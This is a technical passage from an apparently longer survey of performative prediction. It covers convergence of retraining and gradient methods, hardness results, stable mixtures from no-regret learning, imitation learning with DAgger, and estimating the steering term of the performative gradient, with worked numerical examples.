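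The results so far assume that the learner knows each distribution exactly. For refits on finite samples, the original guarantee required ρ below ½ and a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove convergence without these requirements, even if the learner sees only one example after each deployment. They compare two schedules. Greedy deployment takes one gradient step on one example and deploys the new model immediately. Lazy deployment takes many steps on examples from the current model's data before deploying a new one, which comes close to a full refit.

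With greedy deployment, the expected squared distance to the stable model falls in proportion to 1/k after k deployments, the usual rate for gradient descent on random samples. With lazy deployment, the learner chooses an exponent α, the number of examples between releases grows like kᵅ, and the expected squared distance falls roughly like 1/kᵅ. Ignoring constants, reaching a squared distance of 0.0001 takes greedy deployment about 10,000 examples and 10,000 deployments. Lazy deployment with α = 2 needs about a million examples but only 100 deployments. A navigation company that can easily collect data on trips but has to test every release would prefer lazy deployment.

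The strength of the feedback also matters. As ρ approaches 1, m − εβ approaches zero and greedy deployment slows down, whereas a lazy learner's steps between releases are ordinary gradient descent on fixed data. In a synthetic test, the learner estimated the mean of a bell curve centred on 10 + εθ. Greedy deployment did better when ε was far below the threshold of 1, and lazy deployment did better when the feedback was strong.

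### The credit simulator

The same contrast appeared in the credit-scoring simulator that Perdomo and colleagues had built to test full refits. In the simulator, applicants change the features they can alter from x to x − εθ. The bank fits a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with a penalty of (m/2)‖θ‖², where m = 1000/18,357, or about 0.054. The simulator treats the 18,357 records as the whole population, so there is no sampling noise.

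Of the sensitivities tested, only ε = 0.01 satisfied the condition ρ < 1. Retraining converged in a few rounds for small ε and diverged for large ε. Gradient steps followed the same pattern more slowly, although none of the sensitivities met the condition for gradient steps known at the time. In the two-feature version, retraining at a large ε oscillated across the risk surface and never settled.

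The theorem was very conservative here. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues put m/β at about 0.01 in this simulator and ran it with ε = 100, which makes ρ about 10,000. Retraining still converged to the stable model. This is probably partly because m includes only the curvature that the penalty guarantees for any data, and real applicants' data add more. The simulated response is also mild in one respect, because every applicant shifts a given feature by the same amount, which preserves the differences between applicants.

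Greedy deployment did better than lazy deployment at ε = 0.001, but lazy deployment did far better at ε = 100, by a margin that grew with α. The experimenters partly tuned the step sizes by hand at ε = 100, because the theory doesn't specify any for that case. An ε of 100 is also implausible for a real bank. The features have a standard deviation of 1, so a weight of 0.05 on a feature would shift it by five standard deviations for every applicant.

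### Neural networks

Requiring the loss to be strongly convex in the parameters excludes neural networks, whose loss has many local minima. However, the loss is usually convex in the prediction, and *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) builds on this. Squared error, ½(f(x) − y)², is a parabola in f(x) whatever network computes f(x). The paper therefore lets the data depend on the model's predictions, and measures both the change in the model and the curvature of the loss with respect to those predictions.

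The new sensitivity condition is

χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε‖f − f′‖².

The left side is the χ² divergence, which is the squared difference between the two probability densities, divided by the density of D(f) and summed over all examples. The right side contains the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. Let M be the largest possible slope of the loss with respect to the prediction, m now be the loss's curvature with respect to the prediction, and C limit how much the average squared difference between predictions can shrink when the data shift. If any blend of two available prediction functions is also available, each refit multiplies distances between predictions by at most √(Cε)·M/m, and retraining converges if this factor is below 1.

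Blending the outputs of two networks of a given size does not generally give a network of that size. For networks and squared error, Mofakhami and colleagues prove the weaker result that retraining converges to the neighbourhood of a stable predictor if twice the factor is below 1. This neighbourhood shrinks as the networks become better at approximating arbitrary functions.

The drawback is that the theorem measures changes in the data with the χ² divergence, which is infinite when one model produces examples that another never would. The original credit simulator violates the theorem's condition on a finite dataset, because even a slight shift in everyone's features creates new points. The earth mover's distance would stay small under such shifts, but the theorem fails with it. In the counterexample, a model is a line through the origin with slope a/ε, its data consist of the single point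 x = εa, and the best prediction there is always 3.75. Each retraining therefore replaces a with 3.75/a, so a model that starts at a = 1.5 alternates between 1.5 and 2.5 for any ε.

For their own credit test, Mofakhami and colleagues changed how applicants respond to predictions. An applicant with predicted risk f(x) faces rejection with probability f(x) + δ, and a rejected applicant returns with the alterable features of another randomly chosen applicant. Predictions range from 0 to 1 − δ. The guarantee for networks then requires 2(1 − δ)/δ < 1, or δ above about 0.67. Consistent with the theory, a small network with six hidden units converged at δ = 0.7 and δ = 0.9. Networks with 8, 16 and 32 hidden units also converged.

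At δ = 0.67, every applicant faces at least a 67% chance of rejection whatever the model predicts, so the model's predictions can affect only the remaining 33 percentage points. The result doesn't require the loss to be convex in the parameters, but it still requires the model to have only a weak influence on the data.

### How strong is the influence in deployed systems?

The predictions made by Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System may well have had little influence on student outcomes. From 2012 to 2023, the state's school authority used the system to compute a risk score for every middle school student from more than 40 features. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated it with nearly a decade of data and models in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. In the version published in 2025, they conclude that dropout is structurally determined.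 They question how much individual predictions add where inequality drives outcomes, even if the predictions are accurate and there are effective interventions.

According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the authority gave schools no guidelines on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded how schools responded. If schools did little, D(θ) barely depends on θ, and retraining settles almost at once. Without records of what schools did, however, it is impossible to tell whether a school ignored the scores or acted on them to no effect.

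Strong influence is more likely in online search. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) set out to measure a search engine's performative power, here meaning its ability to steer web traffic by rearranging results. They wrote a browser extension that randomly rearranges the results its users see, to imitate an update to the search algorithm. Because the arrangement is random, differences in clicks between arrangements measure its causal effect. The analysis covers tens of thousands of clicks.

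Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that the effect of a result's position on its clicks gives a lower bound on performative power, if one user's results do not affect another user's behaviour. Performative power could be higher because the search engine could make more drastic changes than the one tested. Hardt (2026) cites the experiment in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* to support his view that in real settings a model's influence is a first-order term, too large to treat as an approximation error.

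ε compares how far the data move with how far the parameters move, so an effect on clicks alone does not estimate it, and ρ also depends on the loss. In search, when two results have almost equal scores, a tiny change in the model can swap them and shift clicks by the full effect of position. The distribution map for that query therefore jumps, and no finite ε bounds its sensitivity. Averaging over many queries may smooth out the jumps, because different pairs of results swap at different parameter values, but this depends on how the scores are spread.

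### Just past the threshold

When ρ exceeds 1, retraining may fail to find a stable model, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, by Ioannis Anagnostides and colleagues, shows that no fast method can be expected to find one in general. The problem is among the hardest in PPAD, a class of search problems in which a solution must exist because a path that starts somewhere in a very large graph must also end somewhere, though following it may take exponentially many steps.

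A simple construction explains why the difficulty begins so close to 1. Take any continuous function T that maps a set of models to itself and whose fixed point is hard to find. Let the population respond to θ with the data point

z = (1 − w)θ + wT(θ),

where w is a small weight, and let the loss be half the squared distance between model and data. The refit is then z itself, so θ is stable exactly when θ = T(θ). Finding the stable model therefore means finding the fixed point of T. Yet ρ is at most 1 + wL, where L limits how fast T changes, and it approaches 1 as w shrinks. The only compensation for a small w is that the learner has to find the stable model more precisely, because each refit now moves it by only a fraction w of the distance between θ and T(θ).

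Let τ be the tolerance, the largest gain predicted from the gradient that is allowed for a move to any other available model. Anagnostides and colleagues prove hardness for values of ρ up to 1 + τ/0.0147, which is about 1.007 when τ = 0.0001. In their hard cases, the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly, apart from a constant, so the hardness arises even with simple functions. They also show, without any unproven assumption about complexity, that a method that gets information about the population only by deploying models and refitting needs, in the worst case, a number of refits exponential in the number of parameters.

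Efficient methods exist when ρ is slightly above 1. A method by Anagnostides and colleagues works when ρ − 1 is at most on the order of τ⁴. A 2025 algorithm by Jelena Diakonikolas works up to the order of τ, but takes longer for high precision. The hardness results also start at the order of τ, so little room for improvement remains.

These results concern worst-case populations and the search for a single model; the problem is easier for a learner that may randomize over models. With one parameter, the stable model is often obvious, as in the example y = 1 + 2θ. The complexity of finding a stable model for ordinary strategic classification is still unknown, though Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that the problem's special structure may make it easier.

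### Strong feedback with a stable signal

Hardt also goes beyond the threshold, by assuming that part of the target does not depend on the model. His example is a video platform that predicts how long a visitor will watch each video. The platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which raises their watch time. But watch time also depends on something the model does not influence, such as the video's quality.

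Let f*(x) be the quality of video x, let f(x) be the deployed prediction, and suppose that the average watch time is

αf*(x) + bf(x).

The positive number α is the strength of the stable signal, and b is the feedback coefficient. In each round, the platform minimizes the expected value of (f(x) − y)² + λf(x)², where the second term penalizes large predictions.

To derive the next model, fix one video and let c be its new prediction. If its average watch time is ȳ, then c has to minimize (c − ȳ)² + λc², apart from a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives c = ȳ/(1 + λ), and substituting the average watch time gives

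fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + bfₜ)/(1 + λ).

This recursion has a fixed point at αf*/(1 + λ − b), and each round multiplies the distance from it by b/(1 + λ). Retraining therefore converges from any starting point when |b| < 1 + λ, so for any positive feedback b, a penalty λ greater than b − 1 is enough. This holds even if how often visitors see each video changes, as long as they still see every video, because the calculation treats each video separately.

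Suppose b = 3, α = 1 and λ = 5. Video A has quality 2 and video B has quality 1, but the first model predicts 0 for A and 4 for B.

| Round | A, with penalty | B, with penalty | A, no penalty | B, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 2.17 | 2 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 8 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 26 | 121 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 80 | 364 |
| Limit | 0.67 | 0.33 | none | none |

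If there is no penalty, the initial mistake grows without limit. Adding the penalty lets the better video overtake the worse one in the fourth round, even though the feedback is three times as strong as the signal.

The model at the limit ranks the videos correctly, but visitors watch A for 2 + 3 × 0.67 = 4 units of time and B for 2, six times what the model predicts. This model is stable only for the penalized loss. For plain squared error, the stable model is αf*/(1 − b), which here predicts −1 for A and −0.5 for B. These watch times are impossible, and they rank the worse video first. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularization can eliminate a problem's meaningful equilibria. In this example, regularization replaces a meaningless equilibrium with one that ranks the videos correctly.

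The platform can also recover b without waiting for convergence. A's prediction rises by 0.33 in the first round and by 0.17 in the second, so the ratio of the second rise to the first is one half. Multiplying this ratio by 1 + λ gives b = 3, and the recursion then gives the signal αf*. This calculation assumes that the averages are exact and that b and the signal stay constant from round to round.

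If only the ranking matters, the platform can rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size before each deployment instead of penalizing them. Hardt proves that for any positive b the predictions then turn towards the stable signal, unless they start in exactly the opposite direction. Each round, the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and the signal falls by at least a fraction b/(α + b) of its current value. With nine parts feedback to one part signal, at most 90% of the tangent remains after each round, so it may take 44 rounds to reduce it to 1% of its initial value.

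These results assume that the best new prediction is an affine function of the old one, meaning a constant plus a linear term. Real watch time cannot keep rising in proportion to the prediction, because videos and days have limited length. Some curved responses are allowed, such as yes-or-no outcomes whose log-odds are affine in the model's score, where the same recursion holds if the platform trains with logistic loss. In general, though, the loss has to match the shape of the response, so the platform would need to know that shape. The model family must also contain the best prediction at every round.

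The correct ranking also depends on b being the same for every video. Hardt allows b to vary between videos, and retraining still converges if the penalty is large enough, but the limit can then misrank them. If λ is still 5 and prominence helps A only slightly (b = 1) but B a lot (b = 4), A's prediction tends to 2/(6 − 1) = 0.4 and B's to 1/(6 − 4) = 0.5, so B ranks higher even though it is the worse video. The stable signal is whatever part of watch time the model does not influence, so it need not be quality and could include the pull of a lurid thumbnail.

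The hard cases of Anagnostides and colleagues also have affine responses, but each parameter must stay between 0 and 1. Hardt's predictions have no such limits, so the stable model is the solution of a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly even when retraining diverges. With limits, one must also work out which parameters end up at 0 or 1, and the number of combinations doubles with every parameter.

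## Stable mixtures of models

A single stable model may not exist, and even when one does, finding it can be PPAD-hard. For convex losses, an institution can avoid both problems by choosing its model at random. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Gabriele Farina and Juan Carlos Perdomo define stability for a mixture μ, which is a probability distribution over models. The institution draws a model θ from μ and deploys it, and the data then come from D(θ). The mixture is stable to within τ if, for every available model θ′,

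E[Risk(θ, D(θ))] ≤ E[Risk(θ′, D(θ))] + τ,

where both averages run over the random draw of θ. On the left, each model predicts its own data. On the right, a fixed rival θ′ predicts the same data, which still come from whichever model the institution drew.

The earlier example, in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise, has no stable forecast, but it has mixtures that are nearly stable. One such mixture puts half its weight on 0.5 and half on 0.49. The forecast 0.5 produces a 0 and a squared error of 0.25, while 0.49 produces a 1 and a squared error of 0.2601, so the average loss is 0.25505. The pooled data are half zeros and half ones, and the best single forecast for them is ½, with a loss of 0.25. The mixture is therefore stable to within 0.00505. Moving the lower forecast closer to ½ makes this gap arbitrarily small, but no mixture is exactly stable. A mixture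 with any weight below ½ has an average loss above ¼, while a single forecast of ½ would lose exactly ¼ on the same data. A mixture with no weight below ½ produces only zeros, which a forecast of 0 predicts perfectly.

The result depends on people responding to the drawn model. If they responded to the average forecast, 0.495, the outcome would always be 1, and a constant forecast of 1 would have zero loss. The assumption fits a school that acts on the prediction it has made for each student. It fits less well for a bank that draws a new model for every application, because applicants adjust their features before the draw and can respond only to the mixture. For the assumption to hold, the bank would have to draw a model, announce it and keep it until applicants had adapted.

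### Stability from no-regret learning

Stable mixtures come out of online learning, the study of learners that choose a model θₜ in each round t and then incur a loss ℓₜ(θₜ). An adversary may choose the loss function ℓₜ after seeing θₜ. The learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus that of the best fixed model in hindsight:

Regret(T) = Σ ℓₜ(θₜ) − min_θ Σ ℓₜ(θ).

The average regret of a no-regret algorithm, Regret(T)/T, has an upper bound that tends to zero whatever the adversary does. In performative prediction, the population takes the adversary's place and responds to θₜ with an example zₜ from D(θₜ). The loss function for that round is ℓ(zₜ; θ).

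If the loss is bounded and a deterministic no-regret algorithm chooses the models θ₁, …, θ_T, then the mixture that gives each model weight 1/T is stable to within Regret(T)/T, on average over the random examples. Farina and Perdomo prove this for every distribution map.

To prove it, fix a rival θ′ and define two quantities for each round:

- the true gain from switching to the rival, Aₜ = Risk(θₜ, D(θₜ)) − Risk(θ′, D(θₜ));
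- the observed gain on the one example, aₜ = ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − ℓ(zₜ; θ′).

The average of the true gains is the amount by which θ′ beats the mixture. The average of the observed gains is at most Regret(T)/T, because θ′ cannot do better than the best model in hindsight. The two averages agree in expectation. Since the algorithm is deterministic, the earlier examples determine θₜ, and only then does the population draw zₜ from D(θₜ). The expected value of aₜ given the past is therefore Aₜ. This makes the errors Aₜ − aₜ a martingale difference sequence, meaning that each has mean zero given everything before it. Their sum therefore has mean zero, even though later errors depend on earlier ones.

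The convergence proof for retraining compares the data from two different models, so it has to assume a limit on how far the data can move between them. This proof uses only D(θₜ) in round t. The next model's data can differ by any amount, because the regret bound holds even against an adversary.

In a single run, the errors may not cancel exactly. If the loss changes at a limited rate as the model changes, the bound for a single run gains a term that shrinks roughly like √(d/T), where d is the number of parameters. The proof also works when the data depend on all earlier models, since the past still fixes the distribution of zₜ. But the guarantee then covers only the sequence of models the institution deployed, because later drawing from the same models in a different order may produce different data.

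The no-regret algorithm closest to retraining is follow-the-leader, which fits each new model to all the data so far. In the threshold example, each new forecast is the mean of the past outcomes. Starting from ½, the forecasts begin ½, 0, ½, 1/3, ½, 2/5, ½, 3/7. The mixture of the first 100 forecasts is stable to within 0.018, and that of the first 1,000 to within 0.0024. Retraining on only the latest batch produces forecasts that alternate between 0 and 1. Its loss is 1 every time, whereas a constant forecast of ½ would have had a loss of ¼. Its regret is therefore high, and the theorem does not apply to it.

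For strongly convex losses, follow-the-leader and gradient descent both give gaps that shrink like (log T)/T. If the loss is only convex, gradient descent gives a gap that shrinks like 1/√T. This case includes the linear loss on which retraining alternated between 1 and −1 forever.

The convexity assumption is harder to drop, because without it a stable mixture may not exist. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, describe a population whose data point z always equals the deployed model θ, a number between 0 and 1. The loss is 1 − (θ − z)², so a model does better the further it is from the data. Every deployed model has a loss of 1, but on the data from any mixture, at least one of the models 0 and 1 has an average loss of at most ¾, so every mixture has a gap of at least ¼. The theorem therefore gives no general guarantee for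 neural networks, whose losses are not convex in their parameters.

Finding a single stable model means meeting a stricter standard of regret than finding a stable mixture does. In *Online Learning with Continuous Variations*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2019) study dynamic regret, which compares the learner in each round with the best model for that round's data. They prove that, for convex losses that vary continuously with the learner's choice, driving average dynamic regret to zero is equivalent to finding a fixed point of retraining. A mixture only has to compete with a single fixed model on the pooled data, and there may be no single model that fits those data well.

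### The likeness to coarse correlated equilibrium

Stable mixtures are closely related to coarse correlated equilibria in game theory. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of strategies, one for each player, and privately recommends to each player their own strategy. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines the equilibrium by the condition that no player gains on average by committing to another strategy in advance while the others follow their recommendations. If all players use no-regret algorithms, their average joint play approaches the set of these equilibria. A stable mixture correlates models with data in the same way, and the learner's only alternative is to commit to a model θ′ while the data still depend on the models drawn from the mixture.

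The likeness is closer when several learners affect the same data, as when several navigation apps share the roads. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* extends the theorem to this case. If every app runs a no-regret algorithm, the uniform mixture over their joint history is stable for each of them. Each draw from the mixture must pick one round and use every app's model from that round. The extended theorem does not require the squares of the learners' feedback ratios to sum to less than 1, as earlier convergence results for several learners did. With a ratio of 0.4 each, that condition allows at most six learners.

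Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weak condition, however. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (2012) shows that such an equilibrium can put all its weight on strictly dominated actions, each of which does worse than some other action whatever the opponents do. So even if we know that players have no regret, we may know very little about how they play.

### Fewer deployments

A no-regret algorithm deploys another model every round. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching a gap of 0.001 takes about 1,000 deployments for a strongly convex loss and a million for one that is only convex. Farina and Perdomo note that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their second paper gives a method that reaches a gap of τ with d parameters in about d log(1/τ) deployments, again up to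 constants and smaller logarithmic factors. For ten parameters and τ = 0.001, that is about 70 deployments.

The method works by elimination:

1. Deploy a model θ from the middle of the region of remaining candidates, collect a batch of data, and compute the average gradient g at θ with those data held fixed.
2. Discard every candidate θ′ for which g·(θ′ − θ) is positive. Because the loss is convex, none of them can beat θ on these data.
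3. Repeat until the region is very small. Every possible rival then gains at most about τ over at least one of the deployed models, each judged on its own data.
4. Choose weights for the deployed models so that no rival gains more than about τ on average.

The last step needs no new data. By the minimax theorem, if for each rival there is a deployed model that limits its gain, then one set of weights on the deployed models limits the gain of every rival. The same theorem gives a short proof that stable mixtures exist for convex losses. Against any one rival, an institution could deploy that rival, which gains nothing over itself. The theorem then implies that, for any positive tolerance, some mixture keeps every rival's gain below that tolerance.

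When τ is below roughly 1/d, no method can do much better. Farina and Perdomo prove this with a population whose response to each model reveals the value and slope of a hidden convex function at that point. The average of any stable mixture comes close to minimizing the function. Coming this close takes on the order of d log(1/τ) queries in the worst case, so finding a stable mixture takes at least that many deployments.

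The factor d restricts the method to small models. With a million parameters and τ = 0.001, it would need about seven million deployments. Gradient descent's bound for convex losses does not depend directly on d and is still about a million deployments.

### From a mixture back to one model

The average of a stable mixture need not be stable, even with weak feedback. This matters because many institutions would rather deploy one model than draw a new one at random, and the average is the obvious candidate. In an example from Farina and Perdomo, the data point is z = 2θ/3 and the loss is ½(θ − z)², so ρ = 2/3 and the only stable model is 0. A mixture that draws 0 with probability ¼ and 1 with probability ¾ is exactly stable, because its average loss is 1/24, the same as that of the best single model on its data. The mixture's average is ¾, which produces the data point ½, so retraining would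 replace ¾ with ½.

Farina and Perdomo therefore use a stronger condition. Let g(θ) be the average gradient of the loss at θ on the data that θ produces, with those data held fixed. The average of g(θ)·(θ − θ′) over the mixture must be at most τ for every rival θ′. This product estimates the gain from switching to θ′, using the tangent to the loss at θ. A convex loss never falls below its tangents, so the true gain is at most this estimate, and the condition implies ordinary stability. The mixture of 0 and 1 fails the condition because the estimated average gain from switching to 0 is ¼. The elimination method produces mixtures that satisfy the condition if its batches are large enough.

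When the loss is strongly convex and ρ is at most 1, the average of such a mixture is itself a model stable to within τ. The proof replaces each member's data with the data that the average model would produce. This changes the gradient by at most εβ per unit of distance from the average, and the curvature m offsets the change. The remaining gap is at most τ plus (εβ − m)/2 times a measure of the mixture's spread, and the second term is zero or negative when ρ ≤ 1.

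This gives the first method for computing a stable model from finite samples when ρ is exactly 1. As ρ approaches 1 from below, the number of deployments it needs does not grow, whereas the number that retraining needs grows without limit. However, the guarantee on the distance to the exact stable model weakens as ρ approaches 1, and there is no such guarantee at ρ = 1.

### Stable mixtures with high losses

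A stable mixture can have a very high loss. Suppose the outcome is y = 1 + 2θ, where θ is the forecast, the loss is squared error, and forecasts must lie between 0 and 10. The performative risk is (1 + θ)², which has its minimum of 1 at θ = 0. Follow-the-leader, starting from 0, raises its forecast by 1 each round until it reaches 10 and stays there. The outcome is then 21 and the loss is 121. No permitted forecast has a lower loss on that outcome, so 10 is stable.

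*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* presents its theorem as explaining why common learning methods do not produce runaway feedback loops. In this example, though, the forecast runs away and stops only at the limit of the permitted range.

The same population also has a stable mixture that forecasts 0 with probability 0.7 and 9 with probability 0.3. The outcome is 1 when the forecast is 0 and 19 when the forecast is 9. Neither forecast is stable alone, since retraining would replace 0 with 1 and 9 with 10. The table compares the mixture with three fixed forecasts. The best of the three on the mixture's data is 6.4.

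| Forecast | Loss on the mixture's data | Loss on its own data |
|---|---|---|
| The mixture | 30.7 | 30.7 |
| Always 0 | 109.0 | 1.0 |
| Always 6.4 | 68.0 | 54.8 |
| Always 9 | 74.8 | 100.0 |

Always forecasting 0 would cut the loss to 1, because the outcome would then always be 1. An analyst who had only the mixture's records would instead conclude that this forecast would more than triple the loss. The definition of stability does not take into account how an alternative model would perform on the data that it would itself produce.

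*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) makes this objection to regret in general and proposes policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost by following an alternative from the start, with the adversary reacting to that alternative. If the population has no memory, a fixed model θ′ would lose PR(θ′) in every round, so vanishing policy regret would bring the average loss down to that of the performative optimum. This is harder to achieve, and the paper proves that if the adversary can remember everything, no algorithm that sees only the losses of its own choices can guarantee that its average policy regret tends to zero.

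*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) argues that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adversary that adapts. For stable mixtures, though, it has a modest interpretation, which is that the institution's own records contain no good reason to switch to any fixed model.

### Dataset aggregation

Stability is more useful when a single model predicts well on the data produced by any model. The mixture's average loss is at most τ above that of the best fixed model on the same data, so when such a model exists, the mixture also predicts well. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) relied on this in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, a decade before the term "performative prediction" was introduced.

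In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert, such as a human driver. Even if it copies the driver well in situations the driver encountered, one mistake can take it towards the edge of the road, where it has no examples to follow and makes more mistakes. In the worst case, a policy that errs in a fraction e of the expert's situations makes about T²e mistakes over T steps. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, that is about 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't compound.

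Ross and colleagues' method, dataset aggregation (DAgger), trains a first policy on the expert's runs. It then runs that policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state the policy reached, adds these answers to the dataset, and trains a new policy on all the data so far. Repeating these steps is follow-the-leader, where the distribution map takes each policy to the distribution of states it visits. Since the average loss over the sequence is low whenever some policy fits the pooled data, at least one policy in the sequence must do well on its own states. Choosing a policy from the sequence at random and running it for the whole task has the same guarantee on average.

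DAgger was tested on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A policy trained only on a human expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were similar and showed little about how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. The expert's answers help because the learner affects only which states come up, not the right action in each one.

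Practitioners often keep the last policy instead of searching for the best one. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, prove that the last policy converges if a ratio much like ρ is below 1, and show that it can diverge if the ratio is above 1. In their example, a policy is a single number x, used as the action in both steps of a task. The first action moves the state to 10x, and the expert would then choose an action equal to the state. The cost is (10x − x)², which is zero at x = 0. But if training starts at x = 1, each new x is ten times the average of the earlier ones, and the sequence runs 1, 10, 55, 220. The guarantee of Ross and colleagues still holds, but its bound is high because no single x fits the pooled data. Cheng and Boots also show that a penalty for departing from the expert can restore convergence. In this example, a penalty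 of λx² does so if λ is greater than 9.

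## Training that counts or ignores its effect on the data

Retraining, small gradient steps and no-regret algorithms all treat the current data as fixed when they choose the next model. The gradient of the performative risk shows what this leaves out. Let p_θ(z) be the probability density of the example z under D(θ), or just its probability if there are only finitely many possible examples. Then

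PR(θ) = ∫ ℓ(z; θ) p_θ(z) dz,

and θ appears twice, once in the loss and once in the density. The product rule therefore gives two terms. The slope of p_θ equals p_θ times the slope of its logarithm, so each term is an average over the current data:

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p_θ(z)], with z drawn from D(θ).

For a small step, the first term is what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, and the second is what they call steering. The factor ∇log p_θ(z) in the second term points in the direction that makes z more common, so a step against the gradient tends to make high-loss examples rarer.

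An ordinary supervised update collects fresh data and averages the gradient of the loss over the examples. This estimates only the first term, however large the batch. Programmers can produce the same effect deliberately by placing a stop-gradient in front of D(θ). A stop-gradient is an instruction that keeps a quantity's value but sets its derivative to zero. Treutlein and Hudson (2023), writing about forecasting systems, point out that no mathematical function does this, so the stop-gradient is a convention about how to differentiate.

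Away from the edge of the permitted set, such training can converge only where the first term is zero. There, to first order, no small change to the model would lower the loss on the model's own data. If the loss is convex, the model is performatively stable. For a neural network, the point may be only a local minimum or a saddle point of that loss.

### Both terms for the coin

For the biased coin, the loss of model θ on data from model φ is ¼ − 2θ(μ + εφ) + θ². Its slope in θ, with φ then set equal to θ, is the first term, 2(1 − ε)θ − 2μ. Its slope in φ is the second term, −2εθ. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, as before, the values are:

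| Model | First term | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, θ = 0.2 | −0.040 | −0.040 | −0.080 |
| Stable, θ = 0.222 | 0 | −0.044 | −0.044 |
| Optimal, θ = 0.25 | 0.050 | −0.050 | 0 |

The log-density formula gives the same second term. Under the optimal model when X = 1, heads has probability 0.725 and a loss of 0.0625, and tails has probability 0.275 and a loss of 0.5625. As θ rises, the log-probability of heads rises at a rate of 0.1/0.725 and that of tails falls at a rate of 0.1/0.275. The formula multiplies each loss by its rate and averages over the two outcomes, so the probabilities cancel, leaving 0.1 × 0.0625 − 0.1 × 0.5625 = −0.05. The 0.1 is ε, which a forecaster cannot learn from any number of tosses under a single forecast.

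The second term can also determine whether training converges. In an example from Miller and colleagues, the data follow a bell curve with mean εθ, and the loss is ½(z − θ)². The first term is (1 − ε)θ, the second is −ε(1 − ε)θ, and their sum, the full gradient, is (1 − ε)²θ. If ε = 2, the model θ = 0 is both stable and optimal. But at θ = 1 the first term is −1, so a supervised update moves θ further from 0. The second term is 2, so the full gradient is 1, and an update that uses it moves θ back towards 0.

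### Why the second term is hard to obtain

To compute the second term, the learner must know how D changes near θ, but data collected while θ is deployed come only from D(θ). The learner can deploy a slightly different model to estimate the change in one direction, but a model with d parameters has d independent directions, and sampling noise can hide a small change in the data.

Gradient descent can reach a poor model even with the exact gradient. In the earlier example with data z = 0.75θ and loss −θz + θ²/2, the loss is strongly convex in θ but the performative risk, −0.25θ², is concave. A single data point has no density, so the second term of the gradient is calculated with the chain rule, as the slope of the loss in z times the slope of z in θ, or −0.75θ. The first term is 0.25θ, so the sum is −0.5θ and gradient descent moves away from 0 until it reaches the edge of the permitted range.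 If that range runs from −5 to 10, a learner that starts at −1 ends at −5, where the risk is −6.25, instead of at the optimum of 10, where the risk is −25.

Some problems are easier, such as Miller and colleagues' example of forecasting an election margin when the forecast itself affects turnout. If the margin shifts linearly with the model's parameters and the loss is squared error, the performative risk is convex however strong the shift. A learner can then use a derivative-free method, which deploys random models close to the current one and estimates the slope from their losses. The method needs no model of the population, but it takes on the order of d²/Δ² samples to come within Δ of the lowest risk.

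### Estimating the missing term

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, estimate the second term from the learner's own deployment history. Their method, performative gradient descent (PerfGD), assumes that the density has a known form and that only some of its parameters, f(θ), depend on the model. For example, the data might follow a bell curve with a fixed variance σ² and a mean f(θ) that varies in an unknown way. The method then works as follows:

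1. Take a number of ordinary gradient steps, and estimate f from the data after each deployment.
2. Fit a slope, df/dθ, to the recent changes in f and θ. This takes at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters.
3. Use the slope to compute the second term. For the bell curve with one parameter, it is E[ℓ(z; θ)(z − f(θ))/σ²] · df/dθ.
4. Take a step with both terms, deploy the new model and return to the second step.

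If the steps are large, f may curve between deployments, making the fitted slope wrong, but if they are small, errors in the estimates of f outweigh the changes in f between deployments. The main convergence theorem covers a one-parameter model with normally distributed data and assumes that the performative risk is convex.

Izzo and colleagues tested PerfGD on synthetic data. In one test, a seller set prices between 0 and 5 for five goods, and demand fell linearly as prices rose. Full retraining kept every price at 5, ordinary gradient steps converged to stable prices that earned less than the optimum, and PerfGD found the optimal prices. In a spam-filtering test where spammers adapted to the filter, PerfGD's performative loss was about 9% lower than that of ordinary gradient steps, and in a regression test it was less than a tenth as large. The data in these tests had the form that PerfGD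 assumes, so the results give little evidence of how it performs when that assumption is wrong. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) extends PerfGD to populations that take time to respond and whose data depend partly on their earlier state.

### Modelling the population first

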